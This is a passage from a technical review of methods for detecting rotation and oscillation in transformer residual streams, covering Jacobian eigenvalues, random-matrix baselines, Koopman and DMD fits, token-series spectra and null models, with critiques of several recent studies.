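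They then trained a small recurrent network on the steps h(l+1) − h(l), including their direction, for every layer and token. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the network averaged 79.3% accuracy on other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear classifier that used the state at one middle layer. A network that received the same steps without their order reached 73.2%, which suggests that the order carries information, although the two networks also differ in design. It is unclear which features of the path the recurrent network uses, so its accuracy is not evidence that correct answers follow a loop, a spiral or any other particular shape.

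*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that a step omits the state it started from. On ARC-Challenge, a linear classifier that used one state near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a network that used only the steps. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, the steps did better on the same dataset, with 82.2% compared with 75.3% for the linear classifier. The two studies trained their networks differently, and the later one chose the classifier's layer by testing several, while the earlier one fixed it in advance. Whether steps work better than states therefore seems to depend on these choices.

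The later paper adds back two limited descriptions of location. One records which of 128 regions contains the final answer token's state, and the other records the directions, but not the lengths, of the answer tokens' states at six middle layers. Adding both to the steps raised accuracy on datasets outside the training set by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the training set.

The location of an oscillation also affects how to interpret it. Adding up the steps shows whether a path closes, but not where the loop lies. A loop of radius 1 around the origin reverses the sign of a coordinate twice per turn. The same loop around a point where that coordinate is 10 only moves it between 9 and 11, so a later layer that depends on its sign would not respond to the motion.

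## Analysing each layer as a linear map

The methods so far examine a network's states, but a researcher can also examine the layers themselves by working out how each one transforms a small change in its input. Near a given state, a layer acts on such changes almost like a matrix, and the eigenvalues of that matrix show whether the layer rotates some directions of the residual stream into others. But almost any large matrix has mostly complex eigenvalues, which indicate rotation, and rotations within individual layers need not add up to a cycle across them.

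### Computing a Jacobian

The Jacobian of layer l is

J_l = ∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + ∂f_l/∂h(l),

where the identity matrix I comes from the residual connection. If the input changes by a small vector δ, the output changes by about J_l·δ. To compute it:

1. Record the state h(l) at one token.
2. Pass that state through block l alone. Automatic differentiation, the software that also computes gradients in training, gives the derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate.
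3. Stack the results as the rows of a square matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 rows and about 16.8 million entries.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and singular values.

The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ splits the layer's action into input directions (the columns of V), how much the layer stretches each one (the diagonal of Σ), and the output directions they map to (the columns of U). Any rotation comes from the difference between V and U, so it can't be recovered from the singular values alone. The eigenvalues do reflect it, because they relate the output to the input in the same coordinates.

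| Matrix | Effect | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Henrici departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ 0.9, 0 ; 0, 0.9 ] | Shrinks | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| [ 0.636, −0.636 ; 0.636, 0.636 ] | Turns by 45 degrees and shrinks | 0.636 ± 0.636i | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| [ 0.5, 2 ; 0, 0.4 ] | Shears | 0.5, 0.4 | 2.10, 0.10 | 0.95 |
| [ 0, 2 ; −0.32, 0 ] | Turns along an ellipse | ±0.8i | 2, 0.32 | 0.83 |

The shrinking matrix and the 45-degree turn have the same singular values, and only the eigenvalues tell them apart.

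The last column measures non-normality. A real matrix A is normal if A·Aᵀ = Aᵀ·A, which means that it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The Henrici departure,

√(‖A‖_F² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖A‖_F,

is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 when the eigenvalues λ account for little of the matrix's size. As the table shows, a matrix can be strongly non-normal with or without rotation.

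Eigenvalues describe what happens when a matrix acts many times, but for a non-normal matrix they can poorly predict the first few steps. Both eigenvalues of the shear are below 1, so every state eventually shrinks to zero, but a state starting at (0, 1) first moves to (2, 0.4), then (1.8, 0.16), (1.22, 0.06) and (0.74, 0.03). Its first coordinate rises and falls without any rotation. This matters in a transformer because each layer acts only once.

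Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* that a small change to a non-normal matrix can also change its eigenvalues a lot. For example, the only eigenvalue of [ 1, 100 ; 0, 1 ] is 1. Replacing the 0 with −0.0001 changes the eigenvalues to 1 ± 0.1i, a rotation of 5.7 degrees.

### Trained and untrained layers

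In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used the last token of each of 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then averaged the Jacobians for each layer and took the eigenvalues of the average. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training, so the study could also include OLMo with its initial random weights.

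About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs in every model and at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts describe each pair as a spiral and conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotating modes at every depth.

They also measured self-alignment, ‖V_kᵀU_k‖_F²/k, where V_k and U_k hold the k = 64 input and output directions with the largest singular values. It is 1 if the directions a layer amplifies most are also those it writes to most strongly, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In Llama, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The table gives average self-alignment for three parts of each network.

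| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Training therefore lowered self-alignment throughout OLMo, and most in the middle layers.

The paper's measurements show that Llama's early layers are not the "near-pure rotators" it calls them. A pure rotation stretches all directions equally, so its largest and smallest singular values are the same and its Henrici departure is 0. In Llama's early layers, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest, and the departure is 0.91, which means the eigenvalues account for only 17% of the matrix's squared size. Low self-alignment shows that a layer responds to some directions and writes to others, which does not require rotation. For example,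 the shear in the first table has real eigenvalues, and its self-alignment for k = 1 is 0.17, well below the 0.5 expected by chance in two dimensions.

Self-alignment rises until the late layers look nearly symmetric, largely because the identity, which is perfectly symmetric, makes up more of their Jacobians. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity and analysed R_l = J_l − I, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of R_l relative to J_l fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth.

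### How many complex pairs to expect by chance

A matrix of random numbers would also have about 98% complex eigenvalues. *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1994) proves that an n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed entries has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues when n is large. This is 51 for n = 4,096, which leaves 98.8% complex, and 40 for Gemma's 2,560 coordinates, which leaves 98.4%.

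If exactly 98% of a layer's 4,096 eigenvalues were complex, 82 would be real, more than in a typical random matrix. The 2016 paper *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* gives a formula for the variance of the number of real eigenvalues, which it credits to Forrester and Nagao. The formula implies a standard deviation of about 5.5. Because the reported share is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 61 to 102. Throughout that range, the trained layers do not have more complex pairs than chance would produce.

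The share of eigenvalues that are complex depends mostly on the size of the matrix. Edelman and colleagues calculated that a 10 × 10 random matrix has 2.93 real eigenvalues on average, so only 71% are complex. The share is higher in a large random matrix because the eigenvalues spread almost evenly over a disc in the complex plane, and few land on the real line. Young (2026) proved in *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* that, for large n, matrices of random +1s and −1s have the same number of real eigenvalues, √(2n/π), as matrices with normally distributed entries.

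A layer's Jacobian is not a random matrix, and a much lower share of complex eigenvalues would have been informative, because symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. But a slight asymmetry can produce a high share. The residual connection does not change the number of complex eigenvalues, because it only adds 1 to each eigenvalue of the update, as in the earlier example, and leaves the imaginary parts the same.

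Suppose M is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 0.1 around zero. The eigenvalues of I + M then fill a disc of the same radius around 1, and about 98.8% of them are still complex. None of them turns a direction by more than about 5.7 degrees per layer, so a full turn would take at least 63 layers. The count in the 2026 study includes even smaller turns, since it covers every eigenvalue with an imaginary part above one millionth.

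The angle and modulus of the eigenvalues are therefore more useful than the number of pairs. If the same matrix acted at each of 32 layers, an eigenvalue's angle would have to be at least 11.25 degrees for the motion to complete one turn. With a modulus of 0.8, the motion would shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size after 32 layers.

In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 at every layer after the first, but after training they spread widely across the complex plane. This change is better evidence of learned rotation than the 98% figure, although some layers are strongly non-normal, which makes the angles of individual eigenvalues uncertain.

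### Why turns in each layer need not form a cycle

Even large turns in every layer may not bring the state back. A rotation takes place in a plane, and the next layer may turn a different plane. A 90-degree turn about the x-axis moves (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y), and a 90-degree turn about the y-axis moves (x, y, z) to (z, y, −x). Doing one after the other gives

(x, y, z) → (y, −z, −x),

which is a 120-degree turn about the direction (1, 1, −1). Repeating either turn alone brings every state back after four steps, but alternating them takes six. If the axis and angle change at every layer, there need not be any period.

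Layers with only real eigenvalues can also combine to produce a rotation. A reflection is a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvalues are real, but two reflections across lines 22.5 degrees apart combine into a 45-degree rotation. The eigenvalues of individual layers therefore cannot determine whether several layers together produce a rotation.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured forward alignment, ‖U_lᵀV_{l+1}‖_F²/k, which is high when one layer writes to the directions that the next layer amplifies most. It averaged 0.016 in Llama, almost exactly chance, and 0.032 in trained OLMo, twice chance. Without the identity, trained OLMo averaged 0.060 and reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. If neighbouring layers applied the same map, forward alignment would equal self-alignment, which averages 0.56 in Llama's late layers. The near-chance result in Llama therefore makes a shared rotation unlikely,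 but the evidence is indirect because forward alignment compares the directions that layers stretch most, not the planes that they rotate.

This result can hold alongside the coupling between layers reported by Aubry et al. *Transformer Block Coupling* studied 38 models and found that, after training, the leading singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian, with the identity excluded, nearly match those of other layers. Its measure compares input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions. If every layer reads the same direction v and writes to the same direction u, at right angles to v, the layers are perfectly coupled but their forward alignment is zero.

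Some of the disagreement remains. Aubry and colleagues explain why states grow exponentially with depth by assuming that the input and output directions coincide. The low self-alignment of R_l in Llama suggests that these directions mostly differ. If they did coincide, a shared map would make the state grow along fixed directions, without rotating.

Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight the paths are. They rescaled each step to length 1, added the steps together, and divided the number of layers by the length of the sum. This score is 1 for a straight line, √32 ≈ 5.7 for 32 steps at right angles to one another, and infinite if the rescaled steps form a closed loop. It averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones, so training made the paths straighter.

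The product of all the Jacobians, J_31···J_1·J_0, gives the combined effect of the layers on a small change in the first layer's input. Fernando and Guitchounts found that its effective rank in Llama was only 6.7, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. Therefore, only about three rotating planes can carry much of the change through the whole stack, although the individual layers contain thousands.

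They then used the Schur decomposition to remove the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian while keeping all its eigenvalues. This raised the effective rank of the product of the Jacobians from 7.1 to 45.4, so layers with the same complex eigenvalue pairs can have very different combined effects.

### Averaged Jacobians and missing tokens

The eigenvalues in this study are computed from the average of 1,000 Jacobians, and averaging can remove rotation or create it. If a layer rotates by +90 degrees on half the prompts and by −90 degrees on the other half, the average matrix is zero. Averaging can also create rotation. The matrices [ 1, 2 ; 0, 1 ] and [ 1, 0 ; −2, 1 ] both have only the real eigenvalue 1, but their average, [ 1, 1 ; −1, 1 ], has eigenvalues 1 ± i, which correspond to a 45-degree rotation that neither matrix performs. Computing eigenvalues for a few dozen individual prompts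 would show whether the average represents them.

Another limit is that Fernando and Guitchounts passed each recorded state through the block on its own, as if the text had only one token. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the token's weight on itself is always 1. In the full text, a head might give it a weight of only 0.1, and so pass on a tenth as much of any change in the token's value vector. A change in the token's query would also shift attention between earlier tokens in the full text, an effect that is lost when there is only one token.

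The influence of one token on another is also missing. Aubry and colleagues include it by computing a separate Jacobian for each pair of tokens. A token cannot influence earlier ones, so the Jacobian of all the tokens together is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the blocks that link each token to itself. Leaving out the other blocks therefore does not change the eigenvalues, but it hides any non-normal growth that passes from token to token. The remaining blocks still need to be computed from the full text. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) instead treats each token's path as a controlled system, in which attention brings in an outside input at every layer.

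### Fitting one map to many transitions

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a linear map from recorded states, without derivatives. Put the states before each transition in the columns of X and the states after it in the matching columns of Y. The map

A = Y·X⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, makes the squared error ‖Y − A·X‖_F² as small as possible. As in the rotation example, the eigenvalues of A give the growth or decay and the angle of rotation per step. The linear map that Jacobs and colleagues fitted to their vision transformer was of this kind.

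A Jacobian describes small changes around one state, while DMD describes whole states across many prompts. The theoretical basis for using a linear map is the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state instead of the state itself. For a map F and a function g, it gives

(K·g)(x) = g(F(x)).

K is linear in g even if F is nonlinear. For example, F(x) = x² is nonlinear, but log(x²) = 2·log x, so the logarithm of a positive x doubles at every step. In general, K acts on infinitely many functions, and basic DMD approximates it using only the coordinates of the state. *ReLaX* (2025) warns that this approximation often introduces spurious eigenvalues in complex systems.

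Kim and colleagues fit a separate map for each layer, using pairs of states from many inputs, because each layer has its own operator. They use the maps' eigenvalues at the start of training to predict which training runs will fail. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) instead fit one map to all the layers together. They do this for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using 100 prompts per subject and seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

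In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the shared map predicted the next layer's state with an average relative error of 0.184. The table shows how the fit varied with depth. Variance explained is 1 minus the squared relative error.

| Transition | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

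Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network is nearly linear except at its two ends, but neighbouring states are already similar. On five subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 0.245, and the fitted map's error was 22% lower, at 0.190. The measure is also generous, since an error of 0.245 at a single layer would count as 94% of variance explained.

The fitted maps contain information about the subject. Kayal and Dashti compared subjects by the 50 strongest modes of their maps, the eigenvectors that contribute most to the states. Each subject's closest match belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Maps fitted to two halves of a subject's prompts were each other's best match in 97% of cases. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that a subject's average state might distinguish subjects equally well, so these results do not show that the layers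 share a map.

### When a shared map is an artefact

If the layers apply different linear maps A_l, the pooled fit returns their weighted average,

A = (Σ A_l·C_l)·(Σ C_l)⁻¹,

where C_l is the sum of x·xᵀ over the states x that enter layer l. The order of the layers has no effect on the result.

In the example of the two 90-degree turns, suppose the first 16 layers each turn every state about the x-axis, the next 16 each turn it about the y-axis, and the prompts' states are spread evenly in all directions. The pooled fit then has eigenvalues 0.25 ± 0.66i, which correspond to a turn of 69 degrees and a 29% loss of length at every step. This suggests a damped oscillation with a period of 5.2 layers, although every layer preserves length and turns by exactly 90 degrees. The fit still looks respectable because it explains 50% of the variance, while predicting no change scores −33%.

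Kim and colleagues use a filter that can detect such cases. For each eigenvalue λ, with left eigenvector u (a vector satisfying u\*·A = λ·u\*, where \* is the conjugate transpose), they compute

‖u\*·(Y − λ·X)‖ / ‖u\*·X‖

and reject λ if this ratio is above 0.1. In the example, it is 0.71 for the complex pair.

The filter fails when the map has enough free parameters to fit every transition. One prompt in a 32-layer model gives 33 states in thousands of dimensions. If the first 32 are linearly independent, some matrix reproduces all 32 transitions exactly, even if the path was a random walk. The ratio is then zero for every eigenvalue.

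Pooling many prompts reduces this freedom but doesn't eliminate it. *Intrinsic Structure* notes that the states at each layer have their own distribution, partly because the residual stream grows with depth. If different layers' states lie in different directions, a single matrix can apply a different rule to each layer. The maps in Kayal and Dashti's study have rank 100, enough for two to three directions per layer across the 36 layers.

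Predicting layers that were not part of the fit directly tests whether layers share a map. For example, one could fit the map to layers 3 to 18, use it to predict layers 19 to 33 on new prompts, and compare its error with the error from fitting a separate map to each layer and from predicting no change. Running the map on its own outputs would also be useful, because a claim about a cycle depends on many steps in a row, and small errors can accumulate over those steps, as they did in the repeated blocks that Jacobs and colleagues trained only on single steps. Kayal and Dashti start each prediction from the true previous state, so their errors cannot accumulate.

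## Looking for oscillation across tokens

A series of one layer's states across tokens can be far longer than a series across layers, and the same weights produce all of its states. But each state also depends on a new token, so an oscillation in the series may simply reflect one in the text.

### Computing the series

Run the model on a text and save the state h(t) after one layer at every token t. Leave out the first token, whose extreme values would swamp the others, and subtract the mean m of the remaining N states. The autocorrelation then compares states k tokens apart:

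C(k) = mean of (h(t) − m)·(h(t+k) − m) / mean of ‖h(t) − m‖².

As in a similarity matrix, a period of p tokens shows up at p, 2p, 3p and so on, here as peaks.

For the power spectrum, apply the Fourier transform to each coordinate j and add up the squared magnitudes:

P(k) = Σ_j |Σ_t (h_j(t) − m_j)·exp(−2πikt/N)|².

Here k is the number of cycles over the whole text, so the period is N/k tokens. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026) follows a single feature by projecting the states onto one direction before the transform. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) uses a cosine transform and summarizes the spectrum as an effective number of frequencies, which is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy. This number is 1 if a single frequency holds all the energy and N if the energy is spread evenly.

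A single spectrum for a long text can be misleading because the statistical properties of the series change as the text goes on. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied two language models and found that the autocorrelation depended on the position in the text, and that states at later positions varied along more dimensions. It therefore helps to compute the spectrum in several shorter windows and check whether a peak recurs.

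A third measure is the cosine between successive steps v(t) and v(t+1), where v(t) = h(t+1) − h(t). This is the directional curvature defined earlier, applied to tokens instead of layers.

### A step cosine of −0.4

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured this cosine in more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts were school mathematics problems, court opinions, science questions and programming tasks. Each model wrote up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Anderson then ran the whole text through the model again and recorded the final layer's states.

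The average cosine was −0.40 in six of the eight combinations of model and subject, and −0.42 in the other two (code and mathematics in the smaller model). Anderson calls this a universal oscillatory signature. In Anderson's interpretation, 0 would indicate a random walk, and the negative value means that the state zigzags because attention and MLP layers pull it in opposing directions.

But a negative cosine is what we should expect from states that have little to do with one another. Two successive steps share the state h(t+1), which the first step adds and the second subtracts. Measured in units of the states' average squared distance from their mean, the dot product v(t)·v(t+1) averages 2C(1) − 1 − C(2), and the squared length of a step averages 2 − 2C(1). Now suppose that the series forgets its past geometrically, so that C(k) = φ^k. The cosine is then approximately

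(2φ − 1 − φ²) / (2 − 2φ) = −(1 − φ)/2.

The approximation is good if the steps have similar lengths. Independent states have φ = 0, which gives a cosine of −0.5. With φ = 0.2, the cosine is −0.4, which matches Anderson's result even though there is no oscillator.

The value for independent states also has a geometric explanation. In a space with many dimensions, three independent states of similar length form a nearly equilateral triangle. The three steps around the triangle add up to zero, and *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that three vectors of similar length that add up to zero lie about 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two of the steps is therefore about −0.5.

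Zero is the right baseline for a random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent step. A transformer instead starts each token's stream from that token's own embedding, so weakly related states are a more natural baseline than unrelated steps.

The step cosine can also miss a real oscillation. The table compares it with the autocorrelation for five artificial series.

| Series of states | C(1) | C(10) | C(20) | Cosine between steps |
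|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Short memory, φ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Rotation with a period of 20 tokens (60% of the variance) plus independent noise (40%) | 0.57 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| The same rotation without noise | 0.95 | −1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Alternation between two states | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second and third series have the same step cosine, although only the third oscillates. Taking differences amplifies the fastest changes and nearly removes slow ones, so noise dominates the steps. The autocorrelation and the spectrum both distinguish the two series easily. The spectrum has a sharp peak at a period of 20 tokens for the third series and no such peak for the second. Anderson doesn't report the autocorrelation, the spectrum, or a control with shuffled or independent states.

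Steps between tokens can't be used to test the explanation in terms of attention and feedforward layers. Each step is the difference between two final states, and each state is a sum of sublayer outputs. The difference doesn't show whether the outputs within either sum opposed each other. Testing that would require comparing the attention and feedforward outputs at the same token and layer.

Other measurements make an architectural constant unlikely. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) uses the same measure expressed as an angle, with −0.4 equal to 113.6 degrees. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the angle fell from the early layers to a minimum near the middle of the network. In untrained Pythia, it was high at every layer, about the same as for the embeddings, so a sharp zigzag does not depend on anything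 the layers have learned. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that paths in Gemma-2-27B were straightest in layers 15 to 25 and bent again towards the end of the network. Shuffling the words of the text removed much of the straightening. The step cosine therefore varies with layer, training and word order, and Anderson's constant may describe only the last layer of two related models.

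### Where real periodicity can come from

If the autocorrelation or spectrum does show a clear period, the next question is what produces it.

| Possible source | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | Rewrite the text so that the repeats are longer or shorter | The period changes with the length of the repeats |
| Lists and code layout | Compute the spectrum of the token embeddings, or of a series that marks line breaks | The same peak appears before any block has run |
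| Position encoding | Average the states at each position over many unrelated texts | The peak survives the averaging |
| Feedback from generated tokens | Feed the model a fixed text that it did not write | The peak disappears |

If every item in a list is 12 tokens long, the line breaks alone can produce peaks at 12 tokens and at fractions of it, such as 6, 4 and 3. Adding three tokens to every item should move the main peak to 15. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) computes the spectrum of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token. A peak that appears in both this spectrum and the activation spectrum may come from the rhythm of the text.

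A similar problem arises in a study that ordered states by numerical value instead of position. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. It found the same peaks in data on how often each number token occurs in text. An LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) had a stronger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a simple classifier did no better than chance at predicting a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. A peak therefore need not come from the network's computation or hold information that the network can easily use.

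Position encoding, which gives the model each token's position, affects the series differently in different models. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream, so any periodicity in those vectors enters the states directly. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the position, so a recording of the rotated keys will oscillate by construction. Rotary encoding affects the stream less directly. If a text consists of one repeated token, all the value vectors in the first block of a rotary model are identical, and attention returns the same vector whatever weights it assigns. The same holds in every later block, so the states are constant along the text. A repeated token is therefore a useful test input, though a special start token would break the argument, because its value vector differs from the others and its distance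 from the current token varies.

Replaying a model's own output in a single pass, as Anderson did, does not remove the effect of feedback. Because attention only looks backwards, the replay reproduces the states from generation, apart from rounding errors. If the model got stuck repeating a phrase, the replayed text still contains the repetition. With a text from another source, the model's states do not affect which tokens follow. Hosseini and colleagues used fixed texts from other sources and compared each with a shuffled version. If a period seen during generation disappears with such a text, feedback was probably needed to create it. If it remains, the text itself may have the same period, and the other controls in the table still apply.

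### Temporal integration and metastability in GPT-2

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) borrowed two measures from research on brain recordings. They had GPT-2-medium, a model with 24 blocks, generate texts of 256 tokens, and recorded 32 randomly chosen coordinates from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, giving 128 series per text.

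Ugail and Howard's first measure, which they call hierarchical integration, describes how long fluctuations in a series persist. They replaced each series with its running total, cut the total into windows of s = 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and subtracted a fitted straight line from each window. The size of the residuals grows roughly as s^H, where H is the Hurst exponent. H is 0.5 for a long series without memory, and persistent fluctuations raise it. They gave the highest score to H = 0.7, a value typical of the waking brain.

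For metastability, they filtered each series to keep only periods between about 7 and 20 tokens, and estimated the phase θ_i(t) of each filtered series i. They then computed

R(t) = |mean over i of exp(iθ_i(t))|,

which is 1 if all the series are in step and near 0 if they are unrelated. (In the exponent, the i that multiplies θ is the imaginary unit.) Metastability, M, is the standard deviation of R over time. The composite measure is the average of the integration score and M, after rescaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all 75 texts.

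There were five conditions with 15 texts each.

| Condition | H | M | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning or explanation | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Prompts to repeat a word or phrase | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, with much more random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, with 12 of 16 attention heads removed from each of the last four blocks | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
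| Reasoning prompts, with noise added to the weights of the last four blocks | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

Ugail and Howard conclude that the composite can reliably distinguish these regimes, but of their four reported comparisons with ordinary reasoning, only the one with random sampling remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They also report t = 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, while the means and standard errors in their results imply a t of about 7.9.

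Simple baselines come close to both components. If 128 phases are independent and random, the standard deviation of R is

√((4 − π)/(4 × 128)) = 0.041,

the same as the highest value in the table. The measurements therefore give no sign that the coordinates move in and out of step more than unrelated series would. Nor does the filtering show that they oscillate, because a filter that keeps periods of 7 to 20 tokens turns even pure noise into waves with those periods. The Hurst exponents need no long memory either. With windows this short, the geometric series from the previous example gives an H of about 0.67 for φ = 0.2 and about 0.73 for φ = 0.3, which covers the whole range in the table.

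The differences between conditions may still be real, but they could come from differences in the text, since repetition prompts and random sampling both change what the model writes. The comparison with the damaged models has the same problem, even though their prompts and sampling settings match those of the intact model. The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, the recordings came from blocks 1 to 10, and later blocks can influence earlier ones only through the generated tokens. Feeding a damaged model's text to the intact model would therefore reproduce the recordings almost exactly.

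Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effect could come from altered text, and recommend recording from the damaged blocks and matching the texts' statistics. Their robustness checks varied the layers, coordinates and random seeds used in the analysis, but not the text. When the analysis used only blocks 1 and 4, the model with missing heads scored 0.444 and the intact model 0.196, which reverses their order in the main results.

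To separate the effect of the damage from that of the text, one could give the intact and damaged models the same fixed passages and record from blocks 20 to 23. Any difference would then come from the damage. To test whether the text alone explains the low score for repetition, one could feed the intact model a human-written passage and a repeated phrase, and compute the same measures on the token embeddings. If the repeated phrase already scores lower there, the blocks need not have created the difference.

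## Setting null models and detection limits

The rotation count in Llama 3.1 8B was close to that of a random walk, the share of complex eigenvalues matched that of random matrices, and noise with a short memory also gives a step cosine of −0.4. In each case, comparison with a null model changed how the measurement should be interpreted. A weaker null model would not have revealed the problem, so the null model has to suit the claim being tested. Negative results also need a calculated detection limit, because an analysis that finds no cycle may have been unable to detect one.

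### What each null model preserves

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | The set of values | Every relation between neighbouring states | Does the order of the states matter at all? |
| Random walk with matched steps | The size of each step | Any relation between one step and the next | Could unrelated steps of these sizes produce the result? |
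| Smooth noise with matched covariance | The mean, the variance and the similarity of nearby states | Any preferred period | Is there a peak beyond what smoothness produces? |
| Phase-randomised surrogate | The power at every frequency | The alignment between frequencies | Is there structure that a linear process cannot produce? |
| Untrained weights | The architecture and the text | Everything the model learned | Does the result depend on training? |
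| Shuffled input | The trained weights and the tokens in the prompt | Grammar and most of the meaning | Does the result depend on word order? |

Shuffling tests only whether the values are independent, which is too weak a test to support a claim about cycles. Neighbouring layers have similar states, and any slowly changing series has most of its power at long periods. In a random walk of 32 values, the 32-layer period accounts for about 61% of the variance on average. After shuffling, each period longer than two layers accounts for 6.5% on average, and a share above 19% at a given one of them would be significant at the 5% level. Most random walks would exceed that threshold at the 32-layer period and be wrongly counted as cycles.

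A random walk is a stricter comparison. It can be built from recorded states by randomly reversing the sign of each step h(l+1) − h(l) and adding the steps up again. This preserves the size of each step in every coordinate, including any growth with depth. If the states drift, the average step should be subtracted first and restored afterwards, because the random signs would otherwise remove the drift.

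Smooth noise suits series that keep returning towards a mean. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, describe a simple version:

x(t+1) = m + φ·(x(t) − m) + e(t),

where m is the mean of the data, φ is their autocorrelation at a distance of one step, and e(t) is independent noise with 1 − φ² times the variance of the data. Take a pure cycle with a period of eight layers. Its autocorrelation is 0.71 at one layer, −1 at four and 1 at eight. Noise with φ = 0.71 matches the first value but gives 0.25 and 0.06 for the other two, so the cycle stands out. The match has to stay this crude. A null model that copied the whole autocorrelation would copy the cycle too.

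### Phase-randomised surrogates

Phase randomisation copies exactly that. Theiler and colleagues' procedure is as follows:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the series.
2. Keep the magnitude at each frequency but add a random angle to its phase, with opposite angles at positive and negative frequencies so that the result is real.
3. Invert the transform to obtain a surrogate series.
4. Compute the same statistic Q for the data and for many surrogates, then divide the difference between the data's value and the surrogates' mean by the surrogates' standard deviation.

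Every surrogate has the same power spectrum as the data. If the data's spectrum has a peak at a period of eight layers, every surrogate's spectrum has a peak of the same height there, so comparing them cannot show whether the peak is larger than chance would produce. For example, the surrogate of a pure sinusoid is the same sinusoid shifted along the axis.

The surrogates can test for structure that depends on how the frequencies line up. For example, Theiler and colleagues use the statistic

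Q = mean of (x(t+m) − x(t))³ / mean of (x(t+m) − x(t))²,

where m is now a chosen time lag. Q is far from zero when a series rises and falls at different speeds. The sawtooth 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, … rises in three steps and falls in one, so Q is −2 for m = 1. Its surrogates average 0, but their standard deviation is 1.41, which puts the sawtooth only 1.4 standard deviations away. It contains just two frequencies, and random phases often make an equally lopsided wave out of them.

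A series should therefore be much longer than both its main period and the time over which its oscillation stays regular. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1992) considers how the second condition limits such tests. In the earlier paper, 512 values were enough to detect nonlinearity in a chaotic series with as much noise as signal, but transformers have far fewer layers than that.

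The Fourier transform treats the first value of a series as if it followed the last, so a coordinate that grows with depth has a large jump there, which adds spurious high frequencies to the surrogates. The method also assumes that the statistical properties of the series stay the same throughout, so a series can fail the test simply because it grows.

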